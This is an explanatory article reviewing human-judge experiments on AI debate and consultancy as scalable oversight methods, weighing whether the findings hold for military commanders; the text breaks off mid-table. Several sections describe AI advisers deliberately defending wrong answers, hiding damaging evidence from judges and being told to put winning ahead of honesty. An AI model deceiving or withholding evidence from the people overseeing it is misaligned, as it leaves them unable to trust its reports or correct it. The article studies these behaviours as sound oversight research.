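# Experiments in which people judge AI debates, and whether their results would hold for military commanders short of time

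## What are AI debate and consultancy, and why might a commander use them?

In AI debate, two advisers, usually AI systems, argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge must choose between them. The judge is typically a person who knows less about the matter than the advisers do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea at the AI company OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), as a way to train AI systems to tell the truth about things that people cannot check. Researchers have since tried it on human judges, mostly in comparison with consultancy, in which the judge hears from one adviser who may be arguing for a wrong answer. Judges usually did better with debate, but most of them were students, researchers and paid annotators answering questions about short stories. A military commander who has to pick a plan within the hour is in a different position, and the experiments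 alone do not show whether the results transfer to other people and other tasks.

Suppose an AI system proposes that a brigade commander cross a river at the northern bridge before dawn. (Military staffs call a candidate plan like this a course of action.) The plan rests on several hundred estimates of fuel, road capacity, bridge strength and enemy positions, which the system took from more reports than the staff could read in a day. The staff can check only some of the estimates, and they do not know which ones would make the plan fail if they were wrong. The plan also reads well, but *The Machine Staff*, a War on the Rocks article on AI in military headquarters, warns that officers may trust polished output that they did not build, and that coherent prose can hide a weak assumption.

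Now a second AI system, with access to the same reports, argues against the plan, saying that the bridge cannot carry the brigade's heaviest vehicles. The first system replies that engineers reinforced the bridge in the spring. The commander still has not read the reports, but now has one small question to ask an engineer, which is whether the bridge can carry those vehicles.

The case is invented, but parts of it have real counterparts. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, described an experimental Pentagon project in which several AI agents criticise war plans and flag weaknesses that human planners neglected. People have done this job for longer. Another article in War on the Rocks recounts how the US Army, after its planning failures in Iraq, founded a school in 2004 to teach red teaming, the practice of attacking your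 own side's plan before the enemy does. Neither is strictly debate, because the critic need not defend a rival answer and no judge has to choose between two sides.

The case is an example of a general problem, which Irving and his co-authors explain by ranking tasks by difficulty. People can demonstrate the easiest tasks, such as picking up a block, and a machine can learn them by imitation. People cannot perform some harder tasks, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. For the hardest tasks, a person can neither produce the answer nor tell a good one from a bad one that looks good. Researchers call the search for ways of supervising AI on these hardest tasks scalable oversight.

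### The 2018 proposal

The debate game of Irving and colleagues runs in five steps.

1. Two AI agents receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads everything and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
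5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each agent to win as often as it can.

Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument instead of listing all the merits of both places. This can replace a full comparison only because each agent has every reason to pick its strongest point, so Alice would have used a better objection to Bali if there were one.

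All of this depends on the assumption, which the paper states as a claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent that lies will lose to an opponent that finds the flaw, and both agents do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper expresses the hope that this holds at every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every situation where neither agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

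They support the hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Suppose a judge H can carry out only quick checks. Alone, the judge can settle a question q if the check H(q) answers it directly. With one adviser who supplies a piece of evidence x, the judge can settle any question of the form ∃x H(q, x), or "is there an x that passes the check?" If an opponent may reply with y, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), or "is there an argument x that survives every possible reply y?" Each further exchange adds another layer. If the number of exchanges may grow with the size of the question (polynomially), and both sides play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory,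 however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Alice states how many primes there are below about a million, and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Until then, the judge has done nothing harder than addition. The bridge in the commander's case corresponds to that last number.

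Irving and colleagues call these results analogies only. The theorem assumes perfect players and a judge who makes no mistakes on the small final step, but a human judge may not understand that step or may refuse to believe it. The two agents must also be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent fails to refute. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda also from 2018, treated the central assumption as something to test. It raised two questions that also apply to a commander: whether the assumption holds outside subjects where statements are easy to check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

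Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a training exercise, whereas a commander who reads a debate before giving an order is using it to check one decision. Once training has made the agents honest, a user can ask a question, take the answer and stop at step 2. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training on the judge's verdicts is complete. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.) Without that training, the commander gets an opponent that looks for flaws, which may be useful, but no assurance that honesty is the winning strategy.

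### Consultancy, and why the adviser is wrong half the time

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate, to test whether the second adviser helps. The judge sees a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and talks to a single consultant. The experimenters assign the consultant an answer at random, so half of all consultants defend the wrong one, and the judge does not know which consultants those are. To keep the comparison fair, the experimenters gave the consultant 1,500 characters a round and each of the two debaters 750.

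No sensible commander would keep an adviser who was wrong half the time. Consultancy experiments use one partly because of how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the training rewards answers that merely sound true. Consultancy simulates the worst case, in which an adviser seeks the judge's approval regardless of the truth.

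Random assignment also gives consultancy the same starting probability, or prior, as debate. In a debate over two answers, one side is right and one is wrong, so a judge who has read nothing has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. If the consultant were right nine times in ten, a judge who always agreed would score 90% without judging anything. When the consultant is right half the time, always agreeing scores 50%, and anything the judge scores above that comes from telling good arguments from bad ones.

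Because of this rule, a result showing that debate beats consultancy does not show that debate beats a competent single adviser, which is the comparison a commander would ask about. Kenton and colleagues concede that an adviser who is wrong half the time is probably easy for debate to beat. An adviser who chooses which answer to defend is closer to a staff officer or a planning tool, which recommends the option it rates best and is, one hopes, right more often than not. Kenton and colleagues also tested this arrangement, called "open consultancy", but to measure how far training on the judge's verdicts would amplify mistakes that the AI system already makes.

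Experimenters have also varied what the judge may do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a static debate, in which the judge only reads the finished transcript, and an interactive one, in which the judge can ask questions after each round. In both versions they assigned the debaters opposite answers, as Michael's group did. Unlike the 2018 game, where nobody has to lie, this guarantees that every debate contains a false case for the judge to detect.

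### Information asymmetry and calibration

In 2018 there were few tasks at which AI systems were clearly better than people. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that an advantage in knowledge stands in for an advantage in reasoning. This set-up is called information asymmetry. In one version they proposed, two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is. The judge cannot see the photograph, but each debater may reveal a single pixel. The studies by Michael's and Khan's groups used science-fiction stories instead. The debaters had the whole story, which averaged about 27,700 characters in Michael and colleagues' sample, while the judge had only the question, the two answers, the arguments and any short passages the debaters quoted. General knowledge was almost no help because the stories were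 fiction.

Kenton and colleagues call this limit on the judge artificial, and expect the lasting differences between people and very capable AI systems to include reasoning and creativity as well as knowledge. The river crossing involves gaps in both information and skill. If the commander has not read an engineer's report, a quotation from it can supply the missing information, but no quotation will enable a tired officer to follow a calculation that weighs several hundred estimates against one another.

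Accuracy is one measure of a judge. Another is calibration, the match between how confident judges say they are and how often they are right.

- A judge who reports 80% confidence in each of fifty verdicts and gets forty right is well calibrated.
- A judge who reports 95% confidence in each of the fifty and also gets forty right is just as accurate, but overconfident by 15 points.

The difference matters to a commander, whose confidence determines whether to act now or send someone to look at the bridge. To encourage judges to report their true confidence, Michael and colleagues scored each one by the formula log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally assigned to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to prolong the session. Under this rule, judges can expect a lower score if they overstate their confidence. A judge who is privately 80% sure can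 expect about −0.72 by reporting 80% and about −0.92 by reporting 95%, before any deduction for length.

### What the experiments had that a command post may lack

Whether the findings transfer depends on conditions that the experimenters could take for granted or arrange.

1. Ample time. Michael's judges decided for themselves when to stop, and another round was cheap: under the scoring formula it paid for itself if it raised the judge's probability for the right answer from 80% to about 83%. A commander's deadline may come from the enemy, and a late decision can be worse than a doubtful one.

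2. No danger. A wrong answer about a science-fiction story hurt nobody, and the judges did not have to choose while under threat or after a night without sleep.

3. Checkable quotes. Software confirmed that each marked passage stood word for word in the story, and Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only passages with that mark. Irving's group regarded something of the kind as essential, since it is useless to debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. In fiction, moreover, what the narrator reports is normally what happened. An intelligence report can contain the quoted words and still be false, because the enemy set out decoys, and secrecy rules may keep the commander from seeing the source at all.

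4. A known right answer. The question writers had marked one answer as correct, and the researchers kept only questions on which readers with unlimited time had agreed. Michael's judges even learned after each session whether they had been right. A commander finds out how the chosen plan went and never how the rejected one would have gone.

5. Judges with no stake. Michael and colleagues paid by the hour whatever the score, with a place on a leaderboard as the main incentive, and their judges came to each question without a strong opinion. A commander answers for the outcome and may have favoured the northern bridge before either system produced a word.

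## Do judges who cannot see the evidence do better with two opposed advisers than with one?

In two experiments, judges who could not see the story they were asked about did better with two opposed advisers than with one, by about ten percentage points each time. Two earlier experiments, run by New York University researchers in 2022, found that judges did about as well without opposed arguments as with them, but those judges could open the story. Researchers have since disputed how far to trust the ten-point gain and whether the single adviser was a fair comparison.

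### The null results of 2022

Nearly all of these experiments used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question has one right option and three wrong ones. For the debates, researchers kept only the right option and a wrong one that other readers had found tempting.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one answer or the other. Each argument had at most 500 characters, plus up to three short passages from the story as evidence. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer, which is harder to defend.

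The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds for each question and could open the full story. One version of the task gave them only the story, a second added the writers' passages, and a third added both the passages and the arguments. The workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the passages but no arguments. On the roughly half of questions whose wrong option was tempting by two separate tests, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with passages, and 71.7% with passages and arguments.

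The writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other, and nobody pointed out a false claim to the judge. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, kept only the better half of its 32 judges and allowed five minutes for each judgement. Accuracy was 74.8% for judges who saw the story and the passages, 72.8% for those who also saw the arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments, a difference small enough to be chance. Judges could abstain, and the arguments still made no difference when the researchers changed the payments so that answering made sense only for a judge at least 75% sure.

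These judges could read the story themselves, and a good reader may learn more from five minutes with it and a few well-chosen passages than from two debaters who are each trying to win. A commander whose staff can find the deciding report and read it in five minutes is in much the same position and, on this evidence, would gain little from a debate.

### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2022 experiments, did not give the judge the story at all. They started with QuALITY questions that most readers got wrong when they had only 45 seconds, but that every reader with unlimited time got right. They then dropped any question that a reader could settle from a sentence or two, because a debater could have won it with a single quotation. In 91% of the debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%, so most judges started with little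 idea which answer was right.

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debating team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. Nobody judged two questions about the same story. The human debaters stood in for future AI systems that argue well. In further sessions, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, played the advisers.

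In a debate, the two debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge, the first debater and the second debater then took turns until the judge chose to stop. A debater could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn and a consultant up to 500, so each round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. The researchers collected 413 sessions.

| Condition | Sessions | Judges correct | Average rounds | Characters quoted per round | Calibration error |
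|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | 0.17 |

With human advisers, judges' accuracy was ten percentage points higher in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04; if the two procedures were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25). The debaters thought some of the answers marked as correct were arguable or plainly wrong, so the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. Debate judges, who never saw the story, scored about 84%.

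The 74% figure for consultancy averages sessions with honest consultants and sessions with dishonest ones, who had the wrong answer to defend. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. (Refusing to answer questions would have given them away, because the judge knew which answer they were defending.) If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, judges were right about 88% of the time with an honest one, which is at least as often as with two debaters. The second adviser therefore helped in the sessions where the first one was wrong.

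When GPT-4 played the advisers, adding a second one made no detectable difference to how often judges were right. GPT-4 was a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because its lies were easy to spot and judges stayed somewhat suspicious even when it was honest. It was also a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much of the story per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated passages already quoted, against 3% for the humans. Judges also rated it much lower for engaging with its opponent's points, and an opponent is little use to a judge if it can't find the damaging passage or doesn't press it.

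To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the final verdicts into ten-point bands of confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps. The average gap was 11 points for judges of human debates and 17 for judges of human consultancies. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be right more often than they claimed in human debates and less often in human consultancies. Above 90%, judges in every condition were overconfident. When judges of human debates reported 95% confidence or more, they were right 88% of the time. A commander who skips further checks only when nearly certain would be skipping them in the range where these judges were overconfident.

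Judges of human debates were also the only group whose average score beat −1, the score a judge would get for reporting 50% at the outset and stopping there. They averaged −0.89, while the other three groups averaged between −1.16 and −1.24. Michael and colleagues attribute those lower averages to the points deducted for long sessions.

### Debates between AI systems

Khan and colleagues repeated the design with stronger AI debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a later OpenAI model, and generated 16 drafts of each turn, keeping the one that a model acting as the judge rated most persuasive. Julian Michael, who had led the earlier experiment, told Quanta Magazine that this group had made the models "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results".

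Khan's group trained 30 paid annotators as judges and kept the 21 who tended to agree with the others and explained their verdicts well. The researchers avoided selecting on accuracy because that would have required the answer key. In the test phase, which lasted four weeks, the judges answered 47 questions, each about a different story, without learning whether they had been right. Every session had three rounds and a 900-word total limit, whether one adviser spoke or two.

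The researchers reported 88% accuracy for debate and 78% for consultancy, based on 953 judgements. To measure how well people could guess, they later showed judges only the question and the two answers, and these judges were right 60% of the time. The guessing test used a different set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from debate over no adviser is approximate.

Khan's group tested static and interactive versions of both debate and consultancy. (In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo, rather than the human judge, questioned the consultant.) Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). They were equally accurate in static and interactive debates, which surprised the researchers, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

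That surprise helps to explain the null results of 2022. Michael and colleagues had pointed to three differences between their experiment and the earlier ones: their debates had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always had to expect another rebuttal; their judges could ask questions; and their judges could not see the story. Khan's static debates had a fixed length and no questions from the judge, and accuracy was still 88%. The hidden story is the most likely of the three explanations, though better arguments may have contributed. Some tests by Khan's group with AI judges are consistent with this. When the judge had the same information and ability as the debaters, debate did worse than simply asking the model on nine of ten sets of questions about subjects such as science and general knowledge.

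### Why judges went wrong

Both groups of researchers reviewed the sessions in which judges chose the wrong answer and labelled the causes, often more than one per session.

In consultancy, by far the most common cause of mistakes was that the judge could not get the evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael's group found this in 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, and Khan's group found it in 74% of theirs. Khan's group explains that when a consultant produces no passage that counts against its answer, the judge cannot tell whether no such passage exists or the consultant is hiding it.

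In debate, the most common cause of mistakes was the honest debater using the evidence badly. This accounted for 46% of the mistakes in Michael's human debates and 67% of those in Khan's. Typically, the honest debater did not quote a passage in the story that would have settled the matter. In 38% of Michael's mistaken debates and 25% of Khan's, the judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence, and some of Michael's judges stopped too early. In 26% of Khan's mistaken debates, the answer was hard to prove by quotation.

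The second adviser thus points out what the first left out, which judges are bad at finding themselves. Judges were right more often with human debaters than with human consultants, even though the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and the consultants revealed 5.8%, so the amount of evidence does not explain the result. Judges in the debates saw passages that an opponent had picked because they hurt the other side's case.

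Michael and colleagues conclude from this pattern that debate should work better as AI systems improve, because honest debaters should stop missing the decisive passage. They expect consultancy to get worse, because dishonest consultants should get better at concealment. They also admit that dishonest debaters would improve, and that some of their 84% may reflect false cases that a more skilled debater would have won. Their percentages come from a small sample of about 25 mistaken consultancies and 24 mistaken debates, so the 46% is probably 11 sessions. Khan's percentages rest on roughly 100 mistaken consultancies and 60 mistaken debates.

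Some of the benefit may come from hearing a second case, even if the advisers never respond to each other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), suggests that part of the gain in the hidden-story experiments comes from advisers retrieving evidence, since the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) helps separate the effect of a second case from that of the advisers' responses to each other, though only with an AI judge. It tests "double consultancy", in which the judge hears an adviser for each answer but the advisers do not respond to each other. On hard questions the judge was right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two, and 65.7% with a debate. On easy questions the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. Hearing two separate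 cases therefore accounted for more than half of the gain on hard questions and nearly all of it on easy ones.

If the same holds for people, a commander would get much of the benefit from a second, independent brief arguing for the rival plan. The writers in the first 2022 experiment produced something similar, and their arguments did not help the judges, but those judges could read the story.

### How firm is the ten-point gap?

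Michael's result is statistically weak. A standard calculation from the numbers of sessions puts the true advantage of human debate anywhere between zero and about 21 points. The four conditions also make six possible pairs, and only human debate and human consultancy differed significantly in accuracy. A strict correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008, though that is arguably too harsh because this was the comparison the researchers most wanted to make.

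The timing of the data collection is more worrying. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers only devised consultancy in June and added GPT-4 in July, and the pool of participants changed over those months. When regular feedback sessions started, participants had plenty of practice at debate but were still learning how to question a consultant. The advice from those sessions suggests they had a good deal to learn. For instance, judges worked out that they should ask for passages from the beginning and end of the story, or for extracts from parts the consultant had not touched. Some of the ten-point difference may therefore be due to participants having had more practice at debate.

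Judges also differed in skill. Two of them, both members of the research team, together judged 36 human debates and got every one right. Without those debates, accuracy in human debate would be about 79%, although a fair comparison would also remove the consultancies those two judged. Michael and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for differences between judges. In that model, the odds of a correct verdict were about half as high in human consultancy as in human debate (p = 0.0487). The model did not allow for differences between debaters or between stories.

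Khan's experiment has better controls. The debaters were copies of one model, so neither side had the more skilful advocate, and the researchers assigned answers at random. The 953 judgements still come from only 21 people and 47 questions, which makes them less informative than 953 independent ones. Seven smaller rounds before the test phase, with other questions and changes to the debaters, partly make up for this. Debate beat consultancy in every round that included both, and across all the rounds, including the test, judges of static debates were right between 86% and 92% of the time.

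Neither experiment used ordinary judges. Michael's were mostly practised competitive debaters, and Khan's had passed a screening that removed nearly a third of the candidates. This matters more for the absolute accuracy figures than for the comparison between debate and consultancy, since the same kind of people judged both. An officer with no experience of weighing deliberately one-sided arguments may not reach 84% or 88%.

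Khan's judges may also have looked better than they were because companies train their chatbots to be honest. Khan's group found that a debater arguing for the wrong answer sometimes conceded, which revealed the correct answer to the judge. The researchers reduced this problem by using stories long enough to contain some support for the wrong answer, but they warn that debate may work differently with a deceptive model.

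### Was the single adviser too weak?

Even if the ten-point difference is real, it is between debate and a single adviser who defends the wrong answer half the time. *Open consultancy*, a forum post on AI safety, argues that this is the wrong comparison and that researchers should let the single adviser choose which answer to defend.

If true answers are even slightly easier to defend on average than false ones, an AI adviser trained to convince the judge does best by picking the true answer, whatever its motives. Such an adviser might even lead the judge to the right answer more often than a debate would. Suppose that the persuasiveness of the best case for each answer varies from question to question, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and a mean of ε for the right answer and −ε for the wrong one. The judge of a debate picks whichever case turns out stronger, and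 is right with probability Φ(√2 ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a tenth of σ, that probability is about 56%. A single adviser who cannot foresee the random variation will choose the side that is stronger on average, which is the right one every time.

The calculation assumes that presenting two cases side by side does not change how convincing each one is, which the post's author calls unrealistic. A commenter on the post disputes the assumption with an example. A lone adviser can make a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational, or an equally plausible one that it is irrational, and a judge who hears only one case may well accept it, whereas a judge who hears both can compare them. The post's author agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable AI systems, and left it to experiments to find out on which tasks this starts to matter.

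One of the researchers who ran the original experiments also replied, explaining that the even split was meant to give both procedures the same starting point, not to be a way of getting answers in practice. The researcher added that if the consultant may choose its answer, the debaters should have the same freedom, so open consultancy should be compared with an equally open debate.

A commander who already has a decent planning tool needs to know how good a single adviser must be before a second one stops helping. Michael's figures allow a rough estimate. Judges were right about 88% of the time with an honest human consultant and 60% with a dishonest one. If the consultant defends the right answer with probability p, the judge's expected accuracy is 0.88p + 0.60(1 − p), which matches the 84% that judges achieved with human debate when p is about 0.86. A judge who always accepted the consultant's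 answer would reach 84% at p = 0.84. So on questions like these, a single adviser who was right about six times in seven would have served the judge as well as the debate did.

A judge who knew the adviser's record could combine it with the arguments and do better than the formula allows, but a debate in which one side had a good record would also do better than 84%. Such a record is hard to get in war, because a planning tool that has done well in exercises may be much less reliable against an enemy who is trying to mislead it.

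Elasky and colleagues tested a single adviser that chooses its own answer, using AI judges and problems in programming and logic. One model solved a problem and argued for its solution, either alone or against a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score was the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. In three of five combinations of models, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

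The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just noting that they existed. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and none of the judges was human. Still, debate kept its advantage in some cases against an adviser who was not required to lie. A headquarters could at least test both conditions in advance, using exercises to find out whether the second system spots bad plans that staff miss and whether anybody follows up on its objections.

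### Results from 2023 models

The results from human judges who could not see the story are now about three years old. Khan's group finished the main test in January 2024 with a model OpenAI had released the previous November, and today's systems are far more capable. Stronger models could make debate either more or less helpful to judges, since they are likely to be better both at finding the decisive passage and at building a false case around the passages that suit it.

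No newer experiment appears to have repeated the hidden-story design with human judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical paper from September, still cites work from 2023 and 2024 as evidence that debate outperforms consultancy. A month later, Carro, Mester and colleagues reviewed the field in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The only experiments in their review that used human judges and a hidden text were those by Michael's and Khan's groups.

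Carro and her co-authors also ran the most recent large test on people, with 507 participants and with Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, as the adviser. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology, and nobody had a text that the others could not see. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.6% after it, but changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The direction of these results agrees with the earlier experiments. Accuracy after debate was about 30 points lower than in Khan's experiment, but the two figures are not comparable because Carro's group arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

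## Does debate still help a judge who already holds a view?

Two studies suggest that debate still helps a judge who already holds a view, mainly by keeping judges from abandoning a right answer. Judges who began with a wrong answer corrected it about as often after consultancy, in which they heard a single adviser, as after debate, but those who began with the right answer gave it up far more often after consultancy. The hidden-story experiments could hardly have shown this, because their judges started with little idea of the answer. Unlike those judges, a commander has usually formed an opinion before any adviser speaks.

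### Judges who disagreed about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, wanted judges who already held opinions. They surveyed 650 people in the United States about the pandemic and kept 68. Half held mainstream views, and the rest were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges decided whether specific claims were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles.

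Judges' general views of the pandemic did not determine their answers to questions like that. Mainstream judges started with the right answer about 64% of the time and sceptics about 61%, so the study is better evidence about people with strong feelings on a subject than about people who are firmly wrong on the specific question being debated.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the advisers. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after three rounds of argument, during which the judge could ask questions. The researchers instructed the advisers to put winning ahead of honesty. The advisers could cite web pages, including misinformation, that the judge could not open. A session took about 11 minutes. The researchers collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

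| Judges | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy | Gap in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The 15.2% improvement that the abstract reports for mainstream judges is the gap between debate and consultancy at the end. Mainstream judges gained only 6.9 points from debate itself, almost the same as the 7.0 points sceptics gained. The gap is wider for mainstream judges mostly because consultancy made them 7.5 points worse. The gap for sceptics could be chance (p = 0.2), and so could the difference between the two groups' gaps (p = 0.13).

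The abstract of the NeurIPS conference version, also called *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, adds claims about climate change and gives debate's lead as 4 to 10%. The lead was therefore probably smaller on climate than on COVID-19.

Two features of the design favoured debate. First, the researchers ran all the consultancies before the debates, then invited back 51 of the 68 judges, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained themselves best. These judges had by then practised the task, and careful readers may well get more out of two advisers. The selection did not bring in people who knew more, since those chosen were barely more accurate than the full group before hearing any argument. Second, the honest side had better material, because the researchers found factual sources easily but had to search unreliable websites for misinformation. A commander's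 enemy, by contrast, may be working hard to supply the false side with evidence.

### When a single adviser contradicts the judge

Rahman's group also sorted the consultancies by whether the consultant argued for or against the judge's first answer. Since there were two answers, this gives four cases.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant | Sessions | Judges right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed | 135 | 89.6% |
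| Wrong | Agreed | 90 | 18.9% |
| Wrong | Disagreed, correctly | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | Disagreed, wrongly | 140 | 49.3% |

Accuracy fell most in the last case. The judge started with the right answer in all 140 sessions, but after three rounds with a consultant arguing for the wrong one, the judge still had the right answer in only 69. Mainstream judges stayed right 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

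Giving in to the consultant seems to have been a bigger problem than resisting it, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often made judges resist. When a consultant contradicted them, judges adopted its answer in 133 of 223 sessions, or about 60%. They switched more often when the consultant was right (75%) than when it was wrong (51%). But most judges had been right to begin with, so a consultant who contradicted them was usually wrong, and their average accuracy fell.

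Debate's advantage over a consultant depends on the rule that the consultant is wrong half the time. Judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions with a truthful consultant and 37% with an untruthful one. If judges had treated a more reliable consultant the same way, one who was right about 70% of the time would have left them as accurate as debate did. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human advisers would have had to be right 86% of the time to match debate. A less reliable planning tool could therefore match debate on questions like these, where debate left judges right only 70% of the time.

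### How sure the judge was

Debate helped unsure judges far more than confident ones. Rahman's team divided judges by their first confidence rating and reported how often each group abandoned a right answer or corrected a wrong one.

| First confidence rating | Right answers lost: debate / consultancy | Wrong answers corrected: debate / consultancy | Final accuracy: debate / consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
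| Low (0–40%) | 11.8% / 40.7% | 61.5% / 53.6% | 76.7% / 56.4% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 20.2% / 35.6% | 50.0% / 46.5% | 66.7% / 56.3% |
| Strong (70–100%) | 13.1% / 26.7% | 33.3% / 41.9% | 70.7% / 63.4% |

Working backwards from these rates gives each group's starting accuracy. In debates, accuracy rose from about 57% to 77% among judges with low confidence, from about 56% to 67% among those with moderate confidence, and from about 70% to 71% among confident judges. Confident judges in consultancy lost about five points and finished behind those in debates. When confident judges started out wrong, a debate changed their minds only a third of the time. Consultancy may have corrected them more often, though that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.29).

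Debate did improve calibration. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy, so judges who had been through consultancy did worse than if they had always reported 50%. Judges who reported more than 80% confidence were overconfident under both procedures.

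### A stronger adviser and a weaker opinion

Carro and colleagues ran a more useful study of people with mistaken opinions. They chose ten little-known developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs, and first asked each participant a general question, such as whether any supersonic aircraft has ever worked. Somebody who believes that none has will tend to get narrower questions wrong too, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. The researchers called participants "grounded" if their general belief was true and "erroneous" if it was false. The general belief matched the answer to the narrower question about two-thirds of the time.

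The 507 participants were split across five experiments, two of which tested group deliberation. For a lone judge, the comparison of debate with consultancy is between 92 people who each read one debate and 80 who each questioned one consultant. Claude Opus 4.5, as the adviser, had to keep its whole case consistent with the general belief behind its side. In one debate about supersonic flight, the debater on the false side argued that you cannot ban something that does not exist.

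Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). It fell slightly after consultancy, but that change was not significant. Confidence rose after both procedures, from 58 to 68 out of 100 in debate and from 57 to 73 in consultancy.

Counting the people who changed their minds gives a similar picture in both studies.

| Study and procedure | Right first answers lost | Wrong first answers corrected |
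|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
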